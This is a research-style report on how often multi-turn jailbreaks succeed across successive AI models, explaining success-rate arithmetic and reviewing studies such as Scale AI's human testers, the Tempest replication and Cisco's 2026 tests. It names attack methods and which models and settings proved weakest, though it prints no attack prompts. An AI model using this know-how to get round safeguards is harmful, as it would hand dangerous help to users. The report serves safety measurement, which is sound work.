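# Multi-turn jailbreak success rates across successive AI models

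## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and how its success is counted

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon or working malware. A multi-turn jailbreak does this over several messages rather than one, and the later messages can build on what the model has already written. Since 2024, academics, companies and at least one government institute have measured how often multi-turn jailbreaks succeed, and some have repeated their tests on successive models. The same batch of test conversations can yield a success rate of 1% or 30%, depending on what the tester counts, so this section explains the counting before the report considers whether newer models resist better.

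### Refusal training and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned to write. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), describes the usual procedure. The model first learns to imitate good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, while limiting how far it drifts from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Constitutional AI, a variant, a model does some of the comparing, using principles people have written. Where the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse.

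Refusal is a learned tendency. No line of code forbids the topic, and the tendency is only as good as the reward model's guesses about situations that nobody labelled. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That worked well against openly malicious prompts but was brittle when the user hid the intent. OpenAI's shorter public account, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who could be a student or could be building explosives. From GPT-5 on, OpenAI has trained its models to give a safe answer, which is often partial or high-level. This is probably better for users, but it makes successful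 attacks harder for testers to count, because a partial answer is neither a refusal nor obviously a success.

Filters operate outside the model, so they can work even when its own training fails. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes both layers of defence. The company trains its model Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, then adds classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful exchanges. The older classifiers examined the model's outputs in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) treats that as a vulnerability, since a reply can look innocent without the earlier conversation. In the newer system, Anthropic runs a check that takes little compute on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) for all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier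 that screens both sides of the conversation.

Developers also try to detect and ban malicious users. In this report, "safeguards" means refusal training, filters and bans. A success rate therefore depends on which safeguards were active during the test, and these can differ between a consumer app and the programming interface that most researchers use. Open-weight models are the extreme case because anyone can download their parameters. Basic techniques then cheaply remove the refusal training, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, and whoever runs the model can leave the filters off.

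### Why a conversation can succeed where one message fails

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write it like this. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t, and the model M returns

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1)),

where H_(t−1) is the history, meaning every earlier message and reply, and the bar reads "given". In a single-turn attack the history is empty. In a multi-turn attack the reply depends on the whole record, including the model's own earlier words.

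According to Zhang and colleagues, this favours the attacker because many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one message. They are less reliable when the intent emerges gradually over a long context, where no single message need look objectionable. The attacker also sees each reply before writing the next message, and an adaptive attacker, whether a person or a program, changes course according to what the model said.

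Not every multi-turn test has an adaptive attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, classifies a multi-turn attack as static if its follow-up messages have fixed wording and are sent regardless of the model's replies. The report's own tests use only follow-ups of this kind. "Multi-turn" can therefore describe anything from a short script to an attack by a patient human expert, who would presumably do much better.

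Part of the advantage of a multi-turn attack comes from having more chances to succeed. Ten turns produce ten replies, and in many tests any one of them can count as a success. When Zhang and colleagues held the number of turns and retries fixed across several published attack methods, some of the methods lost much of their lead.

A judge decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. In its simplest form, the judge is a function J that takes a reply and the harmful request behind it and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or a language model with written instructions, and it may look at the last reply alone or at the entire conversation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, which is what a fully informed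 expert would call a success. Judges make mistakes, and changing the judge can change the success rate even if the model stays the same. For simplicity, the arithmetic that follows assumes that the judge is always right.

### What goes in the denominator

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because published rates usually give the share of attack goals that testers achieved, and a tester may have made many attempts at each goal.

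Take an invented test with 100 harmful requests. The tester holds five separate conversations about each request, and every conversation runs to ten messages. That makes 500 conversations and 5,000 messages. Suppose 50 of the conversations produce exactly one harmful reply each, and that these 50 are spread over 30 of the requests. Then:

- per message, the rate is 50 out of 5,000, or 1%;
- per conversation, it is 50 out of 500, or 10%;
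- per request, with five tries allowed, it is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

All of these are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as "the attack success rate". Results on real datasets can be counted at the same levels. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) released 537 multi-turn jailbreaks containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each. They ran their main comparison on a list of 240 harmful behaviours.

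Whichever denominator is used, the success rate also depends on which replies are judged. Under the standard rule for conversations, as *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes it, the judge sees only the final reply, and the whole conversation is one attempt. The paper also defines a looser rule that counts the attack as a success if any reply in the conversation is harmful. If 20 of the 50 harmful replies in the invented test came before the final turn, the final-reply rule would lower the per-conversation rate from 10% to 6%.

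When a request is tried several times, researchers often write ASR@1 for the success rate with one try and ASR@N for the rate with N tries. Usually, one success in N tries is enough to count the request as broken. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting it as broken only if every try succeeds. If an attack works 90% of the time on a request, ten tries will almost certainly include at least one success, but all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time. The lenient rule seems right for an attacker who needs only one good answer and can recognise it. The strict rule is more informative about whether a method is dependable.

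Neither convention measures the attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the whole query budget. A developer could raise the number of messages an attacker needs from two to forty, and a test with a fifty-message limit would show no change in the success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing denominators to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would not be publishable. They found that in a well-known comparison of jailbreak methods, one method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one.

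### The retry formula, and where it goes wrong

It would be convenient to convert between these rates, and there is a formula that appears to do it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a p of 1%, which gives roughly 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400. These increases come from the number of attempts, not from any change in the model or the attack. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection when attackers can easily make many attempts.

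But the formula is correct only if p is the same for every request, and requests differ. Suppose half of them never succeed and the other half succeed on 10% of tries, so the average is still 5%. Ten tries would then succeed on about 65% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 33% of all requests, but the formula gives 40%. With fifty tries, the true figure is just under 50%, the most it can reach, while the formula gives 92%.

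Over repeated tries, a mix of easy and hard requests always gives a lower total success rate than requests of equal difficulty with the same average chance of success per try. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so extra tries add little on easy requests, which would probably have succeeded anyway. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of every try failing shrinks exponentially with the number of tries on any one problem, but much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, when averaged over a set with a long tail of very hard problems.

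Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the idea into a method of prediction. They describe the spread of odds across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this leads to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends only on α and β. A small α means that many requests sit close to zero, so holdouts disappear slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average request has a 9% chance per try. The simple retry formula would then give 61% after ten tries and very nearly 100% after a hundred. The Beta version gives about 41% and 74%.

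Estimating the odds for each request separately and applying the formula to each is sounder in principle, but with few tries it errs in the other direction, underestimating success. A request that happened not to break during the test is assigned odds of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never break. Feng and colleagues found that projections of this kind from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 12 percentage points on average.

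Independence is the other weak assumption, and perhaps the worse one for multi-turn attacks, because turns in a conversation depend on each other. An adaptive attacker who learns from failures will do better on the tenth try than on the first, so a formula that uses the first-try rate will underestimate the attacker's success. Nguyen and colleagues warn against using it for adaptive attacks partly for this reason. The formula therefore overstates success when requests differ in difficulty and can understate it when attackers learn. In a real test with human attackers, it is hard to know in advance which effect is larger.

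The number of tries allowed per request can change how two models compare. Suppose an old model gives way 5% of the time on every request, while its successor never gives way on half the requests and gives way 10% of the time on the other half. With one try per request, the success rate is 5% for both models. With fifty tries, it is 92% for the old model and 50% for the successor. Rankings can also reverse as the number of tries grows, and Feng and colleagues saw this happen to two attack methods by the fifteenth try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of tries. If a publication gives the rate for only one number of tries, it is safest to compare it only with other models' rates for the same number.

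### Hours and dollars

Some testers measure how hard it is to find an attack that works, rather than how often a given attack works. They generally look for a universal jailbreak, a method that succeeds on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. An attacker can use such a method repeatedly, whereas a single harmful reply may be luck.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the method must extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would give it. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no score would be 100% for every model and could not show a trend, while hours can. But the hours depend on who is attacking, since a novice would presumably take far longer, and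 on whether a known weakness is already public. One search by one team is also a small sample.

FAR.AI estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines as a method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers search with a toolkit that assembles attacks at random from known building blocks. If they find no universal jailbreak, they can state only a minimum cost. FAR.AI says explicitly that the figure is not a market price. It measures how hard an attack is to find with this particular toolkit, and a more skilled attacker could find a better one for less money.

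Both measures keep rising as safeguards get stronger, even after a success rate is stuck near 0% or 100%. They are less useful for multi-turn attacks in particular, because neither hours nor dollars separate the cases where an expert or a toolkit gets through with one message from those that take several.

### What each answer would look like in the data

Newer models might resist multi-turn jailbreaks better than older ones, about equally well, or better only at some developers. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing at least two generations from the same developer (a model and the one it replaced) under the same protocol, with the same requests, attacker, limits on turns and tries, judge and safeguards.

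If resistance is improving, the success rate should fall from one generation to the next at most developers, and it should still be lower when the attacker gets many tries. A successful jailbreak should also take more hours and dollars. If the rate fell for a single try but was no lower by the fiftieth, that would be weaker progress, because it would slow attackers without stopping them.

If resistance is not changing, success rates will vary from release to release without a trend, partly by chance. In a test with one try at each of 100 requests and a true rate of 10%, sampling error is about six percentage points either way, and about eight for the difference between two such models. A drop from 14% to 10% on a test of that size is therefore very little evidence that resistance improved. Rates could also stay level because safeguards and attackers both improved. Testers can check this by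 running the new attacks on the old model too, but only while that model is still available.

Jailbreak success rates diverge when they fall at some developers but stay the same or rise at others, widening the gap between them. A large gap in a single round of tests does not show divergence, because the gap may have been just as large a year earlier. An average over all models does not show it either, because the average changes with the mix of models tested and can stay the same while one developer's models get much safer and another's get worse.

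The choice of attacks can also affect the measured success rate. Timm and colleagues expect attacks copied word for word from public sources to become less effective, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. A test that reuses an old public set of attacks will therefore tend to show improvement even if new attacks would work as well as ever.

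## Research papers of 2024 and 2025: human testers and the TEMPEST replication

The most often quoted success rate for multi-turn jailbreaks, "over 70%", comes from an August 2024 study by Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The figure applies to altered versions of one small open-weight model. In December 2025, another paper reported rates of 96% to 100% for six newer models. The details of the tests do not support reading the two figures as a steep decline in safety over those sixteen months.

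### Scale AI's human testers

The testers used 240 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request independently, each with at most 30 minutes and no limit on the number of messages. A human reviewer had to confirm each success, and Li and colleagues then checked the confirmed successes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rejected about 6% to 12% of these, so the final count is probably low. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

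All four defences were applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Two of them, RR and CYGNET, interfere with the model's internal activations when they move towards harmful output. LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and DERTA trains it to break off and refuse partway through a reply. Li and colleagues added no input or output filters. They imitated interfaces such as ChatGPT's, but say in a footnote that they did not test ChatGPT itself.

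| Defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Human testers, multi-turn | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

In these results, only LAT and CYGNET had both a human success rate above 70% and single-digit rates under automated single-turn attack, though the usual summary applies this pattern to the defences generally. Human testers succeeded 52% of the time against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. CYGNET's 0% rates under automated attack come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human figure.

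Scale published 537 successful conversations, but the percentages in the table imply about 685, so 537 is not the numerator of any of these rates. The difference is presumably because Scale removed many conversations on biology, chemistry and hacking before release.

The comparison also varies both the type of attacker and the number of turns, since the human attackers had many turns and the automated ones had only one. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but no group of testers was limited to a single message, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of a skilled person. Li and colleagues suggest testing humans under that limit in future work. They also caution that the automated attacks were limited by computing steps, while the humans were limited by time.

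In a side experiment on biology, Li and colleagues applied a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge to the same Llama model, then gave testers 240 hours in total to recover answers to 43 questions. The testers beat the six automated attacks combined by about 26 percentage points. They still did worse than against any of the HarmBench defences, even without the 30-minute limit. Li and colleagues suspect that the testers' lack of biological training held them back.

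Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, replayed Scale's 537 conversations to GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, and three other models. They counted 71.5% as successes on GPT-4o and 88.5% on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Every one of these conversations had already worked on another model, so the rates measure how well successful attacks carry over, not how often an attacker succeeds, and the GPT-4o figure does not confirm Scale's 70%. The rates also depend heavily on the threshold for success. The judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and Ha and colleagues counted scores of 0.25 or higher because that threshold best matched two experts' verdicts. If only the maximum score counts, the rate on GPT-4o falls to 39.3%.

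### The original Tempest paper

Human testers are expensive, and many of the attack papers that followed used a language model as the attacker. Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, reported the most striking results. On JailbreakBench, a list of 100 harmful requests, their attack succeeded on 100% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 97% with GPT-4 and 92% with Llama-3.1-70B. (An AI system called Zochi carried out the experiments and wrote the paper, and people checked the results.)

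Zhou and Arel list this as one attempt per request, but each attempt consists of several conversations running in parallel, and a success took 44 to 52 messages on average. They also tested GOAT, an older automated attack. On GPT-4, GOAT succeeded on 46.6% of requests with one conversation of about six messages, and on 87.9% with ten conversations, or 60 messages. Tempest therefore leads GOAT by about 50 percentage points when each gets one attempt, and by about 9 points when both can send a similar number of messages.

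Tempest succeeded on GPT-4 41% of the time when limited to a single line of conversation, less often than GOAT, and 97% of the time with five lines. Five independent tries with a 41% chance each would succeed at least once about 93% of the time, so extra tries alone could account for most of the increase. The 93% figure is an upper limit because requests differ in difficulty. The same calculation for GOAT gives nearly 100% after ten conversations, but Zhou and Arel measured 88%.

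### The replication on ten models

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran a modified version of the Tempest software against ten models from eight developers. The "1,000 harmful behaviours" in the paper's abstract are the 100 JailbreakBench requests, each put to all ten models. The attack succeeded in 839 of these 1,000 cases. Of the more than 97,000 queries, about 31,000 went to the models under test and the rest to the attacking model and the judge.

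The last column below shows the number of messages each model received divided by the number of successes, so it includes the messages for requests that never succeeded.

| Model | Developer | Success rate | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 100% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 100% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 99% | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 99% | 24 |
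| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Deep Cogito | 96% | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 78% | 103 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 73% | 109 |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 55% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 42% | 67 |

All ten models are open-weight, though Young calls them frontier models. The list includes no Claude or Gemini models and none of the models behind ChatGPT.

For the weakest models, a single-turn test with the same opening messages would have found nearly the same attack success rates. Mistral Large 3 received 115 messages for 100 requests, so it almost always complied with the first message. Gemma 3 12B averaged 1.1 turns.

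Of the four models that resisted, Kimi K2 Thinking has the lowest attack success rate, but OpenAI's two models required the most attacker messages per success. Young also reports "average turns to jailbreak" of 10 to 23 for these four, even though conversations were limited to five turns. The averages match the number of stored turns divided by 100 requests, so they are better read as a measure of search effort.

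DeepSeek V3.1 served as attacker, judge and one of the targets. As a check, Young had a second model, Llama Guard 3, classify a sample of 500 conversations, and the two judges agreed on 78.8%. In 74 cases only DeepSeek labeled the conversation harmful, and in 32 cases only Llama Guard did. This bias seems to weaken the findings, since a judge that over-reports harm makes attacks look more successful, but Young describes it as conservative and says it strengthens them. The net difference on that sample is about 8 percentage points, which would matter little for a model with a 99% attack success rate and more for one at 55%.

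Young concludes that Tempest remained as effective as it had been eight months earlier. The paper gives the original result on Llama-3.1-70B as 97%, but Zhou and Arel reported 92%. It also names GPT-4 as the original attacker, but Zhou and Arel used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The judge changed too, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek. Young applied the method to new targets and did not retest any of the three original models. The paper shows that the attack still worked on many models, but it cannot show whether models had become easier or harder to attack.

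### Model size and reasoning

There is little sign that size alone protects a model from jailbreaks. Young found a correlation of only −0.12 between size and resistance, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral were both jailbroken on every request. With only ten models, however, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.55, and the models also differ in who trained them and how. The two GPT-OSS models allow a cleaner comparison, and the difference between their rates of 78% and 73% is within sampling error. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, with a fixed budget of messages, four out of five attacks succeeded more often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than on the 8-billion-parameter version.

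The difference associated with reasoning is larger. Tempest succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. This 55-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Young treats it as the effect of turning on reasoning in an otherwise identical model, but Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate, later model, so further training may account for some of the difference. Young also cites H-CoT, an attack on the reasoning process that cut refusal rates in other models from 98% to below 2%. Reasoning probably helps against general-purpose attacks like Tempest but may not help against attacks that target it.

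In the replication, this pair also comes closest to comparing two generations of one developer's models under the same protocol, and it shows a big improvement.

### Conversations or repeated tries

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that multi-turn attacks succeed about as often as repeated single-turn attempts once the attacker can learn from how a model refuses. If that is right, published multi-turn success rates mostly measure how many attempts the attacker had, and testing single messages with enough retries would work nearly as well.

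Repeated attempts alone could explain some results that seem to show a special multi-turn effect. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents another automated attack, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% for single-turn approaches. Five independent single-turn tries at 35% would reach up to 88% success.

Ha and colleagues' main experiment supports the same conclusion. They condensed each of Scale's conversations into a single message, using three different formats. On GPT-4o, the three formats succeeded in 68%, 81% and 86% of cases, compared with 71.5% for the full conversations. On Llama-3-70B, all three did worse than the conversations, by 4 to 8 points. The paper's main claim is that single messages beat conversations by up to 17.5 points, but this figure uses the best of the three formats for each request, so single messages get three tries and conversations get one. Even without that advantage,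 most of the attacks evidently did not need multiple turns once someone had found the wording.

Many successes in multi-turn tests also come on the first message. *PsychJail* (2026) reports that its five-turn attack typically succeeds on turn one. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three of the four successes came in the first round, and only the fourth, on GPT-5.2, involved the attacker adapting after a refusal. *ADVERSA* ran only 15 conversations, far too few to estimate a success rate, but its results show how a multi-turn test can end up measuring mostly opening messages.

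The best evidence against the argument comes from tests that hold the request fixed and vary the history. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared success rates with and without the earlier conversation. For requests about illegal activities, GPT-4o Mini's rate rose from 0.7% without history to 33.5% with it. An attacker with a 0.7% chance per try would need almost 60 independent tries to have a 33.5% chance of success, so a few retries cannot account for the increase. But averaged over both kinds of request in the test, illegal and offensive, history added only one percentage point for Claude 3 Haiku and slightly lowered the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On offensive requests, history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini harder to jailbreak.

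Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, compared sending the same content as one message with splitting it over several. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split versions 24.1%. The rates were close, but different prompts often succeeded in the two formats. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 42% worked only when split and 8% only as a single message. No attack on GPT-3.5 worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues labelled 382 cases, so the figures for each model rest on few successes, and some disagreement would appear even if an identical message were sent twice. The attacks also did not adapt to the models' replies, so the study did not measure the effect of learning from refusals.

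*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides some evidence about the mechanism. It examined the activations of a Llama model during Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. The model represented its replies as less harmful during the attack than when it received a similar request in one message. Circuit breakers, a defence built around single-turn examples, did not generalise to these conversations. RR and CYGNET belong to the same family of defences, which may be part of the reason Scale's testers got past them. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found that success depended more on how deliberately an attack was organised across turns than on matched increases in length or number of queries.

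These findings conflict less than they seem to, because earlier messages can both help the attacker discover what to ask and change how the model treats the next message. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) tried to separate these effects by deleting messages from the beginning of successful attacks and running the rest in a fresh conversation with new replies from the model. On average, about half of the messages were enough to succeed to the same degree. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the final message alone. The 111 successful five-turn attacks needed an average of 51% of their messages, or two to three.

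So much of a typical automated conversation is search, as the retry argument holds, and the deleted messages may still have been needed to find the later ones. But in most of the longer attacks, the remaining half is more than a single message, and for GPT-4o Mini the history made a very large difference. It seems reasonable to treat retries as the default explanation for a high multi-turn rate, and to accept a separate effect of conversation only where a test allowed as many single-turn attempts. The size of that effect probably also varies between developers, so single-turn tests could rank their models wrongly.

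### Why 70% and 100% do not form a trend

Scale's study used experienced human attackers, requests from HarmBench, and human reviewers backed by GPT-4o for the final judgement. The replication used a language model as the attacker, requests from JailbreakBench, and DeepSeek V3.1 as the final judge. The two studies had no models in common. Scale tested a model with special defences added, while Young tested models as their developers had released them.

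The supposed rise between studies also doesn't hold when the results are sorted by the age of the model. Zhou and Arel's 97% and 100% came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are older than the Llama 3 model that Scale's testers attacked. The spread within each study is larger than this rise. Scale's rates run from 52% to 88% for one underlying model, and Young's run from 42% to 100% within a single month.

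A fairer check on roughly the same period comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put both GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025, through five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They allowed at most ten messages and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Every attack did worse on the newer model:

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| XTeaming | 59.8% | 25.2% |
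| CoA | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 17.6% | 7.6% |

OpenAI's models became more resistant to these attacks during the months when the headline figures seemed to show resistance collapsing. This comparison covers only two models from one developer. Zhang and colleagues note that results for closed models may reflect filters as well as the model itself, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 against attacks that were already public.

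Success rates against more recent models are not near 100% either, at least with few turns. In 2026, Wei and colleagues ran the XTeaming attack for five turns. It succeeded on 80.5% of requests with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, compared with 46.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Five more turns on the failed requests raised Luna's rate to between 22% and 34%, depending on how the attack resumed.

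Looser test rules can still easily produce a high success rate on a newer model. The CoA attack had a success rate of 81.1% on GPT-5 with up to 50 messages and its own, more lenient judge, compared with 11.3% under the stricter rules.

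## Cisco's paired tests of fifteen closed models in 2026

The fairest comparison of generations so far, GPT-4o against GPT-5, covers two models from one developer. Cisco, the networking and security company, published a larger set of results in May 2026. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models (models whose developers don't release the parameters) with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang call the work a snapshot and draw no conclusions about trends, but the 15 models include four pairs in which one model succeeded the other in the same line.

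### What Cisco counted

Cisco tested five Claude models from Anthropic, four GPT-5 models from OpenAI, three Nova models from Amazon, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok counts as two of the 15 because Cisco ran it with and without reasoning. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn tests had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

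Cisco seems to use "conversation" in an unusual sense. Conley and Chang define a multi-turn attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt from turn to turn, which most other studies call a conversation. Their conversations contain about 4.8 such attacks each. The data file behind Cisco's public leaderboard lists 96 categories of harm and five attack strategies, which make 480 combinations, close to the 466 attacks per model. So a Cisco conversation is probably a group of attacks in one category of harm, one for each strategy. The success rate is the share of attacks that reached the attacker's goal.

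The 96 categories include nuclear threats, ransomware, plagiarism, vulgarity and TV piracy, and most get the same five attacks per model. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the most dangerous requests succeed. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, gave a success rate of 88% in a headline about biological weapons, but in the May report that is the rate for one setting of Grok across all categories. A single model's rate in a category with five attacks can only be a multiple of 20%.

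Conley and Chang used success labels already in Cisco's dataset and did not recheck them. They treat the mix of human and automated judging as outside the report's scope, and they don't name the model that played the attacker. They chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so the results describe a deliberately hard test. Cisco tested the models without the filters that a finished product would add. However, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley noted when they launched the leaderboard that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off.

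Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI Defense, a product that tests and protects AI systems, and it argues in its summary of the study that protection has to move outside the model. This gives Cisco an incentive to find high success rates for every model, though not obviously to favour one developer over another. Cisco also works with two of the five developers. Its *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026) describes a collaboration with Anthropic and access to a specialised OpenAI model.

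### How the ranking changes

Multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, and single-turn rates from 2.19% to 64.91%. The table lists ten of the 15 models. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rounded figure from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026).

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
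| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
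| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn success rates between 12% and 14%. According to the report's subtitle, frontier closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. That description fits Gemini 3 Pro and Grok, but more than half of the models had multi-turn success rates below 17%.

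A model's single-turn jailbreak success rate was a poor guide to its multi-turn rate. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning had almost the same single-turn rate, about 34%, but were at opposite ends of the multi-turn ranking. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest single-turn rates but only the tenth-lowest multi-turn rate.

The last column can't reflect only the effect of adding turns, because the Nova models had lower multi-turn rates than single-turn rates. An attacker who may send several messages can always begin with the best single message, so extra turns alone should never make attacks less successful. But the two tests also used different attacks. The single-turn prompts came from a fixed bank built around dozens of known techniques, while the multi-turn attacks used five broad strategies and a different list of topics. Nova Lite was evidently weak against something in the bank that the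 multi-turn attacker rarely used.

For the models whose rates rose, repeated tries could account for much of the increase. If each try on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 2.19% chance of success, about five tries would give the multi-turn rate of 11.16%. The same calculation gives about five tries for Grok without reasoning, between six and seven for Gemini 3 Pro and ten for GPT-5.4. Those are plausible lengths for an automated conversation. This is only a rough check, because the formula overstates the effect of repetition when requests differ in difficulty, and the prompts here also differ. But it means Cisco's figures don't establish that conversation has an effect beyond repetition.

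*Adaptive Adversaries*, an academic benchmark, found a similar pattern when the attacking model could learn from each reply but the defending model saw every message as if it were the first. Success rates were 0% to 1% on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), which Cisco also tested, ranked in the same order as in Cisco's tests, but their rates were much closer together.

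Success rates also depended far more on the model than on the strategy. The five strategies had average success rates between 20% and 30% across all the models. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least resistant models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

### Reasoning on Grok 4.1 Fast

With reasoning turned on, Grok's multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and its single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. The multi-turn drop is too large to be sampling error.

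The drop resembles the gap between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking in Young's replication. The Grok result is better evidence that reasoning itself helps, because Conley and Chang describe it as a change of one setting on an identical model, while the two Kimi models were separate. But xAI offers the two settings under separate model names, and an outside tester can't confirm that nothing else differs between them.

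Grok was still vulnerable with reasoning on. Its multi-turn attack success rate was 43.47%, the third highest of the 15 models. The test used general attacks that did not target the reasoning process.

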